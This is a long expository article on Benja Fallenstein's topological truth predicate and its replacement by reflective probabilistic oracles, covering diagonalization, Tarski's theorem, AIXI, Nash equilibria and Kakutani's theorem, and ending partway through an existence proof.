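# Fallenstein's proposal to replace topological truth predicates with probabilistic oracle machines

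## Why a reasoner cannot simply compute what its world will do

"Oracle machines instead of topological truth predicates" is a forum post by Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that make random choices, including programs that use the same oracle. The oracle replaces the topological truth predicate, a set-theoretic construction that Fallenstein had published in *Topological truth predicates* on 15 November 2014. Paul Christiano suggested the change in a comment on that earlier post because he worried that few readers would follow the set theory. Both constructions aim to model an ideal reasoner that can predict a world containing other reasoners as powerful as itself.

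### The perfect Bayesian agent

Classical decision theory and game theory start from a perfect Bayesian agent. The agent may be unsure which of many possible worlds it lives in, but it knows everything that happens in each one, including the outcome of each action it could take. It gives each world w a probability P(w). For each action a, it adds up P(w) × u(a, w) over all the worlds, where u(a, w) is the utility of a's outcome in w, and then picks an action with the highest total. Fallenstein's agents follow causal decision theory, which ranks an action by what would happen if one set the agent's output to that action and left the rest of the world alone.

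No physical agent meets this standard. Fallenstein gives the example of a deterministic cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by one fixed rule. An agent that is itself a pattern in the grid, and is unsure of the starting state, must work out what the grid will later do from every possible starting state. Fallenstein concedes that this is impossible in practice but keeps the ideal, arguing that a simplified model lets us see which complications come from which features of reality. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) defend idealised models in much the same way, saying that the models are meant to help us understand something and don't have to be run.

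Real agents lack the computing power to predict what their world will do, but the difficulty that prompted Fallenstein's work remains even when computing power is unlimited.

### Programs that do the opposite

The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine. It has a finite list of rules and an endless tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, writes a symbol there, moves left or right and changes its internal state, according to its rules. It never runs out of time or memory, so no ordinary computer can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

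Alan Turing also showed how to turn each machine into a number, usually called a Gödel number, much as Kurt Gödel had done for formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a scheme in which the rule "in state 1, on a blank square, leave it blank, move right, go to state 2" becomes the letters ;DADDRDAA and then the digits 731335311. A program can therefore take another program as its input. One universal machine can imitate any machine when given its number, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's lets us write a program with access to its own source code, or two programs with access to each other's.

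An agent could predict what another agent will do by running the other's code, unless the other agent does the same. In that case, each program simulates a program that is simulating it, and neither finishes.

Nor is there a cleverer shortcut, because of an argument known as diagonalization: one builds a program that does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts of it. Suppose some program H could always tell whether a given program eventually stops. Write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "loops". Whatever H returns about D is wrong, so H cannot exist. This is the halting problem. (Turing's own proof concerned a closely related question, whether a machine will go on printing digits forever.)

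Suppose, then, that the laws of physics give every agent an oracle that correctly reports what no program can compute, the output of any machine, including machines with the same oracle. Fallenstein observes that these laws would also allow someone to build a machine that queries its oracle about whether it will itself output "heads" or "tails", and then outputs the other one. Whichever answer the oracle gives is therefore false. No laws of physics could allow such an oracle, because its description contradicts itself.

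A halting oracle, which reports whether an ordinary Turing machine stops, involves no such contradiction, but it does not solve the problem. It covers only programs without an oracle, and the agents to be predicted now have one. One can add a stronger oracle for the machines that use the first, and a third for the machines that use the second, but no oracle in this hierarchy covers the machines that use it. Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, explains why with another contrary program, which queries an oracle about whether the program itself will loop and loops exactly when the answer is no.

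Setting aside programs that never stop does not remove the obstacle. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015), a set of slides for a talk, considers an oracle that must correctly report a program's output, 0 or 1, when there is one, and may return either value when the program loops. Such an oracle cannot exist, because a program could query it about its own output and return the opposite. That program always stops, so the oracle would have to report its output correctly, but either answer would be wrong.

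Logicians had met this obstacle long before, in sentences instead of programs. Once each sentence φ has a Gödel number ⌜φ⌝, a statement about numbers can double as a statement about sentences. A truth predicate would be a formula T that satisfies

φ ↔ T(⌜φ⌝) for every sentence φ,

so that T holds of a sentence's number exactly when the sentence is true. But a result called the diagonal lemma provides, for any formula, a sentence equivalent to the claim that the formula holds of that very sentence's number. Applied to "not T", it yields a sentence λ with λ ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝), a formal version of "This sentence is not true". The condition on T also requires λ ↔ T(⌜λ⌝). Put the two together and T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝), a contradiction. This proves Tarski's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) states as follows: any theory that extends first-order arithmetic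 and contains the condition for all its sentences is inconsistent. A richer language can still have a truth predicate for a poorer one, just as a halting oracle can cover machines that have no oracle.

### AIXI and its equals

The limits of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal ideal of a learning agent, prompted this work. AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting a string of bits. The hypotheses are all the programs that output such a string. A program of length ℓ starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more, and any program that gets a bit wrong is discarded. AIXI extends the method to programs that receive the agent's actions and return observations and rewards, and it takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI is computable, because the predictor has to handle programs that loop forever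 before producing their next bit. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved the stronger result that no program can reach AIXI's choices even in the limit, by making guesses and revising them. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any environment it considers, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) stresses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) spells out the consequence that a world containing a second AIXI is not among the worlds the first one considers, so theorems that assume the true world is among them do not apply.

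Leaving the true environment out of a reasoner's hypotheses may matter less for prediction than it seems. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian mixture of programs never predicts much worse than any program in it, where a predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. If a program's starting weight was 2^(−1000), the mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most 1,000 bits, however long the data run and whatever produces them. But slides by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor describe an environment that outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely, so ordinary Solomonoff induction loses at least one bit at every step. A predictor that always gives each bit probability 1/2 loses exactly one bit per step, so the guarantee ensures only that Solomonoff induction will do little worse than that in this environment. The guarantees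 for choosing actions are weaker still, because the optimality results for AIXI that Demski and Garrabrant review all assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses.

Fallenstein attributes this problem to the ideal of the perfect Bayesian agent, not to AIXI in particular. On this view, such an agent has to know what happens in every world it considers possible, and AIXI avoids contradiction only by considering worlds weaker than itself.

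### Matching Pennies

The same contradiction had already come up in game theory, where it had a solution. In Matching Pennies, players A and B each choose heads or tails at the same time. A wins a dollar if the choices match, and B wins it if they differ.

| A plays | B plays | Winner | Who would gain by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | A | B, to tails |
| heads | tails | B | A, to tails |
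| tails | tails | A | B, to heads |
| tails | heads | B | A, to heads |

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. Each program definitely plays heads or definitely plays tails, so the outcome is one of the four rows. No row is stable, because in each one the loser could have won by predicting the other's move. The players therefore cannot both predict correctly and respond well. The paper quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who concluded that a machine cannot predict its opponents perfectly while also taking part in the game.

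Letting the players randomise solves this problem. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Suppose B plays heads with probability q. Then A wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. If q = 0.6, A should always play heads, but then B should always play tails, so A should switch to tails, and so on. A is indifferent between heads and tails exactly when q = 1/2. Likewise, B, who wins on a mismatch, is indifferent exactly when A plays heads with probability p = 1/2. If both flip fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

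A set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium, and this is the only one the game has. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.

This removes the contradiction, but game theory needs a full list of the players before it starts and treats them differently from everything else. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano remark that in the real world a player is no more special than a rock or a cloud. In an equilibrium, each player also knows the others' strategies. An agent that has to learn them needs initial beliefs that give positive probability to the others' actual strategies, but those strategies depend on the others' beliefs about the agent. Finding such beliefs is known as the grain of truth problem, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known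 Games* (2025) traces it to the same infinite recursion. Fallenstein's idea was to move the randomness into the oracle, so that players no longer need special status.

### Kakutani's theorem

The contrary machine shows why randomness might be enough. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns "heads" when the machine queries it. The machine outputs the opposite, so it outputs heads with probability 1 − x. The oracle's answers match the machine's behavior only if x = 1 − x. This equation has no solution if x must be 0 or 1, but it has exactly one, 1/2, if x can be any probability. Such an x is a fixed point, an input that a function returns unchanged. Fallenstein's two constructions use somewhat different questions, but they avoid the contradiction in the same way.

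It is easy to make an oracle right about one machine, but it has to be right about infinitely many at once, many of which query it about one another. Fallenstein therefore needs a general theorem that a fixed point exists. The usual theorems for ordinary functions require continuity, and rational choice is not continuous. In Matching Pennies, A's best probability of playing heads jumps from 0 to 1 as q, the probability that B plays heads, rises past 1/2.

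Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem deals with the jump by letting a function return a set of permitted outputs instead of a single one. The theorem applies to a non-empty set S that is compact (in finite dimensions, it includes all its edge points and does not run off to infinity) and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). The function f assigns to each point x of S a non-empty, compact, convex subset f(x) of S. It must also have a closed graph: if a sequence of inputs approaches x, and permitted outputs for those inputs approach y, then y must be permitted for x. Then some point x belongs to its own set f(x).

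In Matching Pennies, player A is indifferent at q = 1/2 and may do anything, so the set of permitted outputs is the whole interval from 0 to 1. That interval fills the gap between the two flat pieces of the graph, and it is convex because any mixture of two equally good actions is equally good. Let S be the set of all pairs (p, q), and let f(p, q) be the set of all pairs of best replies to (p, q). The only pair that belongs to its own set of best replies is (1/2, 1/2), the Nash equilibrium. If an indifferent player had to play heads, there would be no fixed point, because the best replies to (1/2, 1/2) would be heads and heads, from which B would switch.

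Fallenstein uses the infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. A point of S is then a table of the oracle's answer probabilities, with one entry for every possible question. The entries for ties may take any value from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees that a suitable table exists, and there may be many, but it gives no method for finding one.

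## The first version: a truth predicate for set theory

Fallenstein's predicate builds on an earlier way around Tarski's theorem, presented in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 draft by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Fallenstein's institute, MIRI, announced the draft that year in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* and quoted its main claim, that a language can contain its own probability function.

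### The 2013 reflection principle

The draft's function P gives every sentence a probability. P has to be coherent: there must be a probability distribution over models (interpretations of the language) such that P(φ) is the total probability of the models in which φ is true. The language also has a symbol for P, here written Pr, so a sentence can be about its own probability. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) gives the principle that ties the symbol to the function. For every sentence φ and all numbers a and b,

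if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Yudkowsky applies the principle to a sentence G equivalent to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, the principle would give "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.3" probability 1, and since G is equivalent to that sentence, P(G) would also be 1, a contradiction. If P(G) were above 0.3, P(G) would be 0 in the same way, which is also a contradiction. So P(G) is exactly 0.3.

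The open intervals keep this consistent. P gives probability 1 to the claim that Pr(⌜G⌝) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only probability 0.3 to the claim that it lies below 0.3. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, a and b could both be 0.3. P would then give probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) is exactly 0.3", which makes G false, so P(G) would have to be 0. In the comments, one of the draft's authors accepted the loss of exact statements as modest, saying that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimals either.

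Fallenstein kept the fixed-point method and changed most of the rest. Christiano's principle covers every sentence but leaves slight uncertainty about P's own values. Fallenstein's θ takes two sentences at a time and has to be right only about pairs that meet a topological condition, but it is exact for those pairs. Its value is the probability that a device built to follow θ would return "true", not a degree of belief.

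### Defining θ

Fallenstein starts with the language of set theory, which has one basic relation, "is a member of", and can express nearly all of mathematics. Fallenstein then adds a symbol, θ, for a function that takes two natural numbers and returns a real number from 0 to 1. Any such function is called an assignment. Only its values on pairs of Gödel numbers of sentences matter, and θ(φ, ψ) is short for θ(⌜φ⌝, ⌜ψ⌝).

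Fallenstein next fixes a model U of ordinary set theory. A sentence that does not mention θ is either true or false in U, but the truth of a sentence that mentions θ can depend on the assignment, so Fallenstein writes X_φ for the set of all assignments that make a sentence φ true.

A pair of sentences φ and ψ is a query if X_φ and X_ψ are disjoint and open. Disjoint means that no assignment makes both sentences true. Open means that whenever the sentence is true of an assignment θ, there is a finite list of θ's values such that the sentence stays true if changes to those values are small enough, however much the others change. For example, "θ(5, 7) is above 0.2" defines an open set, but "θ(5, 7) is exactly 0.2" does not, because any change to θ(5, 7) makes it false.

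An assignment θ is reflective if it obeys the following rule for every query:

- θ(φ, ψ) = 0 if φ is true of θ;
- θ(φ, ψ) = 1 if ψ is true of θ;
- θ(φ, ψ) may be any number from 0 to 1 if neither is true.

For pairs that are not queries, θ may take any value at all.

Two examples, neither of them Fallenstein's, show what the topological condition does. The diagonal lemma gives sentences φ and ψ such that φ is equivalent to "θ(φ, ψ) is above 1/2" and ψ is equivalent to "θ(φ, ψ) is below 1/2". Both are open and they cannot both be true, so the rule applies.

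| θ(φ, ψ) | True sentence | Value the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| above 1/2 | φ | 0 |
| below 1/2 | ψ | 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | neither | any |

Only 1/2 is consistent, as with the contrary machine.

Now let φ be equivalent to "θ(φ, ψ) is not 0" and ψ to "θ(φ, ψ) is 0". If the value is not 0, φ is true and the rule would require 0. If the value is 0, ψ is true and the rule would require 1, so no value would satisfy the rule. But "θ(φ, ψ) is 0" is not open, since any increase, however small, makes it false. The pair is not a query, so the rule does not apply to it.

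The pair about 1/2 left a value at which neither sentence was true, but the pair about 0 did not. Openness guarantees such a gap whenever each sentence is true of at least one assignment. Any straight line from an assignment that makes φ true to one that makes ψ true contains a point where neither is true, because two disjoint open sets cannot cover the whole line. So a sentence and its negation form a query only if the sentence is true of every assignment or of none, which is how θ avoids Tarski's theorem.

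The gap also limits what one can learn from θ. If θ is 1, then φ is false, since φ would have forced the value 0. But ψ need not be true, because θ may also be 1 when neither sentence is true. Likewise, if a device follows θ, a single answer of "true" rules out φ, and a single answer of "false" rules out ψ.

### Why a reflective assignment exists

The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to the set of all assignments. This set is convex, because any weighted average of two assignments is another assignment, and compact by Tychonoff's theorem on infinite products. Fallenstein says that an assignment θ′ reflects θ if the entries of θ′ are right about θ, meaning that for every query (φ, ψ), θ′(φ, ψ) is 0 if φ is true of θ and 1 if ψ is. Let f(θ) be the set of all assignments that reflect θ. A reflective assignment is a fixed point of f.

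The set f(θ) is nonempty, convex and compact, as the theorem requires. It is nonempty because it contains the table with 1 for every query whose ψ is true of θ and 0 everywhere else. The sentences in each pair must be disjoint, because if both were true, the entry would have to be both 0 and 1. The set is convex and compact because the rule fixes some entries at 0 or 1 and leaves the others free.

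The remaining condition is the closed graph, and this is where the proof needs openness. Suppose the assignments θ₁, θ₂, … approach θ, the assignments θ′₁, θ′₂, … approach θ′, and each θ′ₙ reflects θₙ. One has to show that θ′ reflects θ. Take a query whose ψ is true of θ. Since X_ψ is open, ψ is also true of θₙ from some n onwards. From there on θ′ₙ(φ, ψ) = 1, so the limit θ′(φ, ψ) is 1 too, as required. The argument for φ is the same with 0 in place of 1. (It is enough to check sequences because the table has only countably many entries, a condition that Cole Wyeth raised in a comment on a similar proof in Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles*.)

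The excluded pair shows how the argument fails without openness. Let θₙ(φ, ψ) be 1/n. Then "θ(φ, ψ) is not 0" is true of every θₙ, so every θ′ₙ would have to assign 0 to the pair. In the limit, however, θ(φ, ψ) is 0, so the other sentence is true and θ′ would have to assign 1 to the pair.

Fallenstein also proves a stronger result: one can fix some of the table's entries in advance and a reflective assignment with those entries will still exist, provided that every table with those entries is reflected by another table that also has them. In Matching Pennies, for instance, one can fix the entries that govern the two players at 1/2. Each player is then indifferent, so the rule allows any value for those entries, including 1/2, and the theorem guarantees that the rest of the table can be filled in.

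### What θ offers

θ is a complete truth predicate for sentences of ordinary set theory. If φ does not mention θ, X_φ is either the set of all assignments or the empty set. Both are open, so the pair (¬φ, φ) is a query, and θ(¬φ, φ) is 1 if φ is true in U and 0 if it is false. A device that follows θ could report whether any given ordinary program halts. It could also settle the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms leave undecided.

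Fallenstein imagines a world whose physics allows devices that follow θ. An agent with such a device can choose between two actions a and a′ by asking it one question. Let φ be "a has strictly higher expected utility than a′" and ψ be "a′ has strictly higher expected utility than a". The agent puts the pair (φ, ψ) to the device, takes a′ if the answer is "true", and takes a otherwise. If a is better, θ(φ, ψ) is 0 and the agent certainly takes a. If a′ is better, θ(φ, ψ) is 1 and it certainly takes a′. If they tie, the agent may randomise, but both actions are equally good.

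The pair is a query only if expected utility varies continuously with θ, which Fallenstein ensures by placing a condition on the utility function. Continuity means that if one action has strictly higher expected utility than the other, it still does after any small enough change to θ. A comparison using "at least as good as" would not work, because the slightest change to θ can break a tie.

Agents of this kind play Nash equilibria against each other. Fallenstein promised a proof in the 2014 post and later supplied one, with colleagues, for the oracle version. The result also explains why θ takes two sentences. A one-sentence version would return one value where φ is securely true (small changes cannot make it false) and the other where φ is securely false. If an agent gets the same payoff whatever it does, "a is strictly better" is securely false, so the one-sentence version would force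 the agent to take a′. This would rule out equilibria in which the agent takes a or tosses a coin, although these choices are just as good. With two sentences, neither is true, so the agent may do anything.

### What it costs

Besides ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the construction needs the assumption that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the usual operations. This is equivalent to the existence of a Grothendieck universe, a set large enough to be a model of ZFC, and Fallenstein takes such a set as U. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a set exists, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

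Defining X_φ requires a definition of truth for sentences of set theory. Tarski's theorem rules this out for the universe of all sets, but set theory can define truth in a model that is itself a set. A Grothendieck universe is such a model, with the advantage that terms such as "real number" and "addition" refer to the same things inside it as outside.

The fixed-point argument doesn't depend on U being so large. It would work equally well for a smaller model that contains all the assignments, and ZFC proves that such models exist. The large cardinal is needed only to get a truth predicate for the whole of ordinary set theory, and agents playing a finite game don't need one.

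The model theory is harder to avoid. Fallenstein refers readers who want to check the details to four sections of Kunen's set theory textbook, and expects them to know the product topology. There is also no mechanical test for whether a pair is a query. For any sentence σ of ordinary set theory, we can pair "0 = 1" with "σ is true and θ(0, 0) is 0". If σ is false, no assignment makes either sentence true, and the pair is a query. If σ is true, the second sentence is not open, and the pair is not a query. A test for queries would therefore decide every sentence of ordinary set theory, so anyone who uses θ has to prove openness case by case.

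### How it compares with Christiano's principle

In a comment on the 2014 post, cousin_it asked how the predicate compares with Christiano's principle, and whether one satisfies nice "consistency" axioms that the other does not. Nobody replied in the thread, but the definitions and some later posts answer much of the question.

Coherence is one such axiom. It requires P to respect logic, so P(φ) and P(¬φ) must add up to 1, for example. θ doesn't have to meet this requirement where the rule leaves its value open. In the example with 1/2, θ(φ, ψ) has to be 1/2, but neither sentence is then true, so θ(ψ, φ) may be 0.9 or any other value.

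In exchange, θ is an ordinary real-valued function, whereas P cannot represent itself as one. *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves this and credits the result to Fallenstein. Take a sentence G equivalent to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the reflection principle would give G probability 1, so P(G) must be 1. The principle then gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) > 0.9", to "Pr(⌜G⌝) > 0.99", and so on. With probability 1, all of these hold together with G, so Pr(⌜G⌝) is below 1 by less than any positive fraction. No real number satisfies this, so P gives all its weight to non-standard models, in which the number system contains infinitesimals. The post traces this to countable additivity, which allows infinitely many statements of probability 1 to be combined into one. A measure that is only finitely additive can satisfy a version of the principle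 on standard models.

A coherent P that satisfies the principle must also give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies an internal version of the same principle, as *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows. The author had hoped, with Christiano and Fallenstein, to build a logic that could reason about reflective oracles and so about itself. The 2014 post does not address the corresponding question about θ.

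Both approaches have trouble with endless postponement. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers an infinite line of agents, each of which wants someone to press a button and can either press it or leave it to the next. Under Christiano's logic, and under the later oracle version of Fallenstein's idea, each agent can trust that a successor will press the button even though none ever does. θ does not prevent this either. "Pressing now is strictly better than waiting" is true only if there is some chance that no later agent presses. A change to one agent, however far down the line, can remove that chance, so no finite list of θ's values guarantees that the sentence is true. The sentence is therefore not open, and θ may leave every agent waiting. Fallenstein suggested requiring that sufficiently late actions make little difference to utility, a continuity condition similar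 to the one the 2014 agents already needed.

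## The second version: an oracle for questions about random programs

Christiano's comment prompted the new version. In it, he recalled an earlier construction that seemed to have similar benefits and would suit computer scientists better. He had discussed it with Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, in March 2013, and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April, after a MIRI workshop. He only half remembered it when he read Fallenstein's 2014 post, and found it in his old emails. Another reader, Daniel Dewey, asked for a fuller version that computer scientists without much mathematics could follow, and Fallenstein replied with the new post. Taylor commented that she no longer remembered exactly which formulation she and Christiano had discussed, but she liked this one. She later announced a paper with Fallenstein in *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, where she credited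 the suggestion to Christiano's comment.

### Christiano's sketch

Christiano's and Fallenstein's versions both use probabilistic oracle machines, which are programs that can flip coins and ask questions of an oracle whose answers may be random. In Christiano's sketch, the oracle takes a program M and a whole number n, and returns an estimate of the probability that M outputs 1. Because M might run forever, Christiano only requires the estimate to lie within 1/n of a range, which runs from the probability that M outputs 1 to one minus the probability that M outputs 0. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the range is 0.3 to 0.5, and for n = 10 the oracle may return any rational number from 0.2 to 0.6. If M always outputs 0 or 1, the range is a single point, so the estimate is accurate to within 1/n.

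The estimate sometimes has to be random. For example, a program might request an estimate about itself with n = 10, then output 1 if the estimate is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the estimate were always below 0.5, the program would always output 1, so the estimate would have to be at least 0.9. If it were never below 0.5, the program would always output 0, so the estimate would have to be at most 0.1. The oracle can instead return 0.45 half the time and 0.55 the other half. The program then outputs 1 with probability 0.5, and both estimates are within 0.1 of that.

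Christiano thought that such an oracle exists and that agents using it would play Nash equilibria, but the comment gave no proof.

### Fallenstein's oracle

Fallenstein called the new version a slight simplification. Its oracle takes a program M and a rational number p from 0 to 1, and answers whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p. The question has no margin of error, and it also has no range because Fallenstein restricts it to programs that are sure to give an output.

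In this version, a query is a program that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, whatever oracle it runs with. (Halting with probability 1 is slightly weaker than always halting. A program that flips a coin until it lands heads could in principle go on forever, but the probability of that is zero.)

Let O(M, p) be the probability that the oracle answers "true" about M and p, and let P(M, O) be the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with the oracle O. The oracle is reflective if it obeys the following rule:

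- O(M, p) = 1 if M is a query and P(M, O) is above p;
- O(M, p) = 0 if M is a query and P(M, O) is below p;
- O(M, p) may be any number from 0 to 1 if M is a query and P(M, O) is exactly p;
- O(M, p) = 0 if M is not a query.

Each call to the oracle is a separate random event, even if a program makes the same call twice.

An answer of "true" about a query shows only that the probability is at least p, and "false" only that it is at most p. But a program can find the probability to any precision by repeated halving. It calls the oracle with p = 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten calls narrow the probability to a range of width 1/1024, so for queries the yes-or-no oracle is as informative as Christiano's.

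The definition of a query has to require halting with every possible oracle, not just the actual one. Suppose a query only had to halt with the actual oracle. Let D be a program that calls the oracle on D itself with p = 0, loops forever if the answer is "true", and outputs 1 if it is "false". If the oracle always answered "false", D would be a query that outputs 1 with probability above 0, so the oracle would have to answer "true". If there were any chance of "true", D might loop, so it would not be a query and the oracle would have to answer "false". So no oracle could obey the rule.

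Under Fallenstein's definition, D is not a query, because some oracles would make it loop. The oracle therefore always answers "false" about D, and D always outputs 1. This removes the contradiction, but the oracle's answer is misleading, since the probability that D outputs 1 is above 0. Fallenstein acknowledged in *Multibit reflective oracles* that this version gives useful answers only about programs that halt with probability 1 however the oracle behaves.

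Fallenstein calls the rule's last condition a devious trick because it turns the oracle into a halting test. For any program T that flips coins but makes no oracle calls, there is a program T′ that runs T and outputs 1 if T halts. If T halts with probability 1, T′ is a query that outputs 1 with probability 1, and the oracle answers "true" about T′ and p = 0. Otherwise T′ is not a query, and the oracle answers "false". Fallenstein wanted this test so that a variant of AIXI could discard models of the world that might never halt, but left the details for later.

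The same trick works for programs that call the oracle. For any program Q, a second program can run Q, output 1 if Q outputs 0 or 1, and loop otherwise. The second program is a query exactly when Q is, so calling the oracle once on the second program with p = 0 shows whether Q is a query. Anyone using θ had to prove the corresponding condition case by case.

### A program that contradicts the oracle

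In the new setting, the contrary machine is a program L that calls the oracle on L itself with p = 0.3, and outputs 0 if the answer is "true" and 1 if it is "false". L makes one call and stops, so it is a query. If the oracle answers "true" with probability x, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

| Probability of "true" (x) | Probability that L outputs 1 | Compared with 0.3 | Value of x the rule requires |
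|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | above | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | above | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | equal | any |
| 1 | 0 | below | 0 |

Only x = 0.7 is consistent. The oracle must answer "true" with probability 0.7, and L then outputs 1 with probability 0.3. For a general threshold p, the same reasoning gives x = 1 − p.

Fallenstein and colleagues use the threshold 0.5 in their slides, as does Taylor's summary of this research, *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015). At 0.5, the oracle and the program both behave like fair coins. The example with 0.3 shows that the oracle's answers need exactly the bias that brings L's probability to the threshold, so the oracle cannot toss a fair coin for every question that would otherwise lead to a contradiction.

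Other programs can still predict L. Since L outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle always answers "true" when asked whether that probability is greater than 0.2, and always answers "false" when asked whether it is greater than 0.4. Its answer is random only when the question is about 0.3 itself.

### Choosing between two actions

Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and A′. It has two programs, M and M′, which simulate the outcomes of A and A′ and each return the resulting utility, a number from 0 to 1. The programs can flip coins, so they can represent the agent's uncertainty about the laws of physics. The agent should take A if M's expected utility, E[M], is greater than E[M′], and A′ if it is smaller.

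The oracle compares a probability with a threshold, so Fallenstein turns the difference between the utilities into a probability. M − M′ lies between −1 and 1, so (1 + M − M′)/2 lies between 0 and 1. Its expected value is above 1/2 exactly when E[M] is greater than E[M′]. The agent therefore needs a query N that outputs 1 with probability E[(1 + M − M′)/2]. It calls the oracle on N with p = 1/2, and takes A if the answer is "true" and A′ if it is "false".

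If A has an expected utility of 0.6 and A′ has 0.4, N outputs 1 with probability (1 + 0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6. This is above 1/2, so the oracle answers "true" and the agent takes A. If the utilities are swapped, the probability is 0.4, and the agent takes A′. If they are equal, the probability is 1/2, and the agent may take either action.

Only the expected utilities matter. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while M′ always returns 0.4. Then (1 + M − M′)/2 is 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.3 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is again 0.6.

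The agent makes a single oracle call instead of estimating E[M] and E[M′] by running the two programs many times. Fallenstein and colleagues explain that running the programs could lead to an infinite loop, since the simulated world may contain other agents of the same type. An agent that makes a single oracle call always halts, so a simulation can safely include it.

In Matching Pennies, suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and "true" means heads. If B plays heads with probability q, A expects q from heads and 1 − q from tails. A's query then outputs 1 with probability (1 + q − (1 − q))/2, which equals q. A's call therefore tests whether B plays heads with probability above 1/2, and B's call tests whether A plays tails with probability above 1/2. As before, only a probability of 1/2 for each player is consistent, so they reach the Nash equilibrium even though no one listed them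 as players among the infinitely many programs the oracle handles.

### Turning a utility into a coin flip

We still have to build N. If utilities were always simple fractions, N could run M and M′, compute r = (1 + M − M′)/2, and flip a coin that lands on 1 with probability r. But a utility may be a real number with infinitely many digits, for instance a sum of discounted rewards over an endless future, and no program can finish printing such a number.

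Fallenstein instead has programs print a real number as a sequence of intervals with rational endpoints, each inside the one before, that close in on the number. N reads these intervals one at a time. If the interval shrinks from [a, b] to [c, d], N takes one of three steps:

- it outputs 1 with probability (c − a)/(b − a), the share of the old interval cut off from the bottom;
- it outputs 0 with probability (b − d)/(b − a), the share cut off from the top;
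- otherwise it continues with the next interval.

Suppose r is about 0.707 and the first interval after [0, 1] is [0.5, 0.75]. N outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.25, and continues with probability 0.25. If the next interval is [0.7, 0.72], N outputs 1 with probability 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, outputs 0 with probability 0.03/0.25 = 0.12, and continues with probability 0.08. Multiplying these probabilities by the 0.25 chance of reaching this step gives the totals in the last row below.

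| Latest interval | Has output 1 | Has output 0 | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.7, 0.72] | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

At every stage, the probability that N has output 1 equals the lower end of the interval, and the probability that it is still running equals the interval's width. As the intervals shrink toward r, the probability that N has output 1 approaches r and the probability that it is still running approaches 0. The procedure is like picking a random point between 0 and 1 and reporting whether it falls below r, which usually requires only the first few digits of r.

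If r is itself random, N outputs 1 with probability equal to r's expected value, as the agent needs. N is also a query if M and M′ each print a real number from 0 to 1 with probability 1, whatever oracle they run with. Fallenstein assumes that the agent's models do this.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof follows the one for θ. A point of the space is now an oracle, a table with one entry O(M, p) for every program M and rational number p. An oracle O′ reflects O if, for every query M, O′(M, p) is 1 when P(M, O) is above p and 0 when it is below p, and every entry of O′ for a program that is not a query is 0.

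A reflective oracle is again a fixed point, this time of the map that takes each oracle to the set of oracles reflecting it. The map meets most of Kakutani's conditions for the same reasons as before, but proving that its graph is closed requires a new argument.

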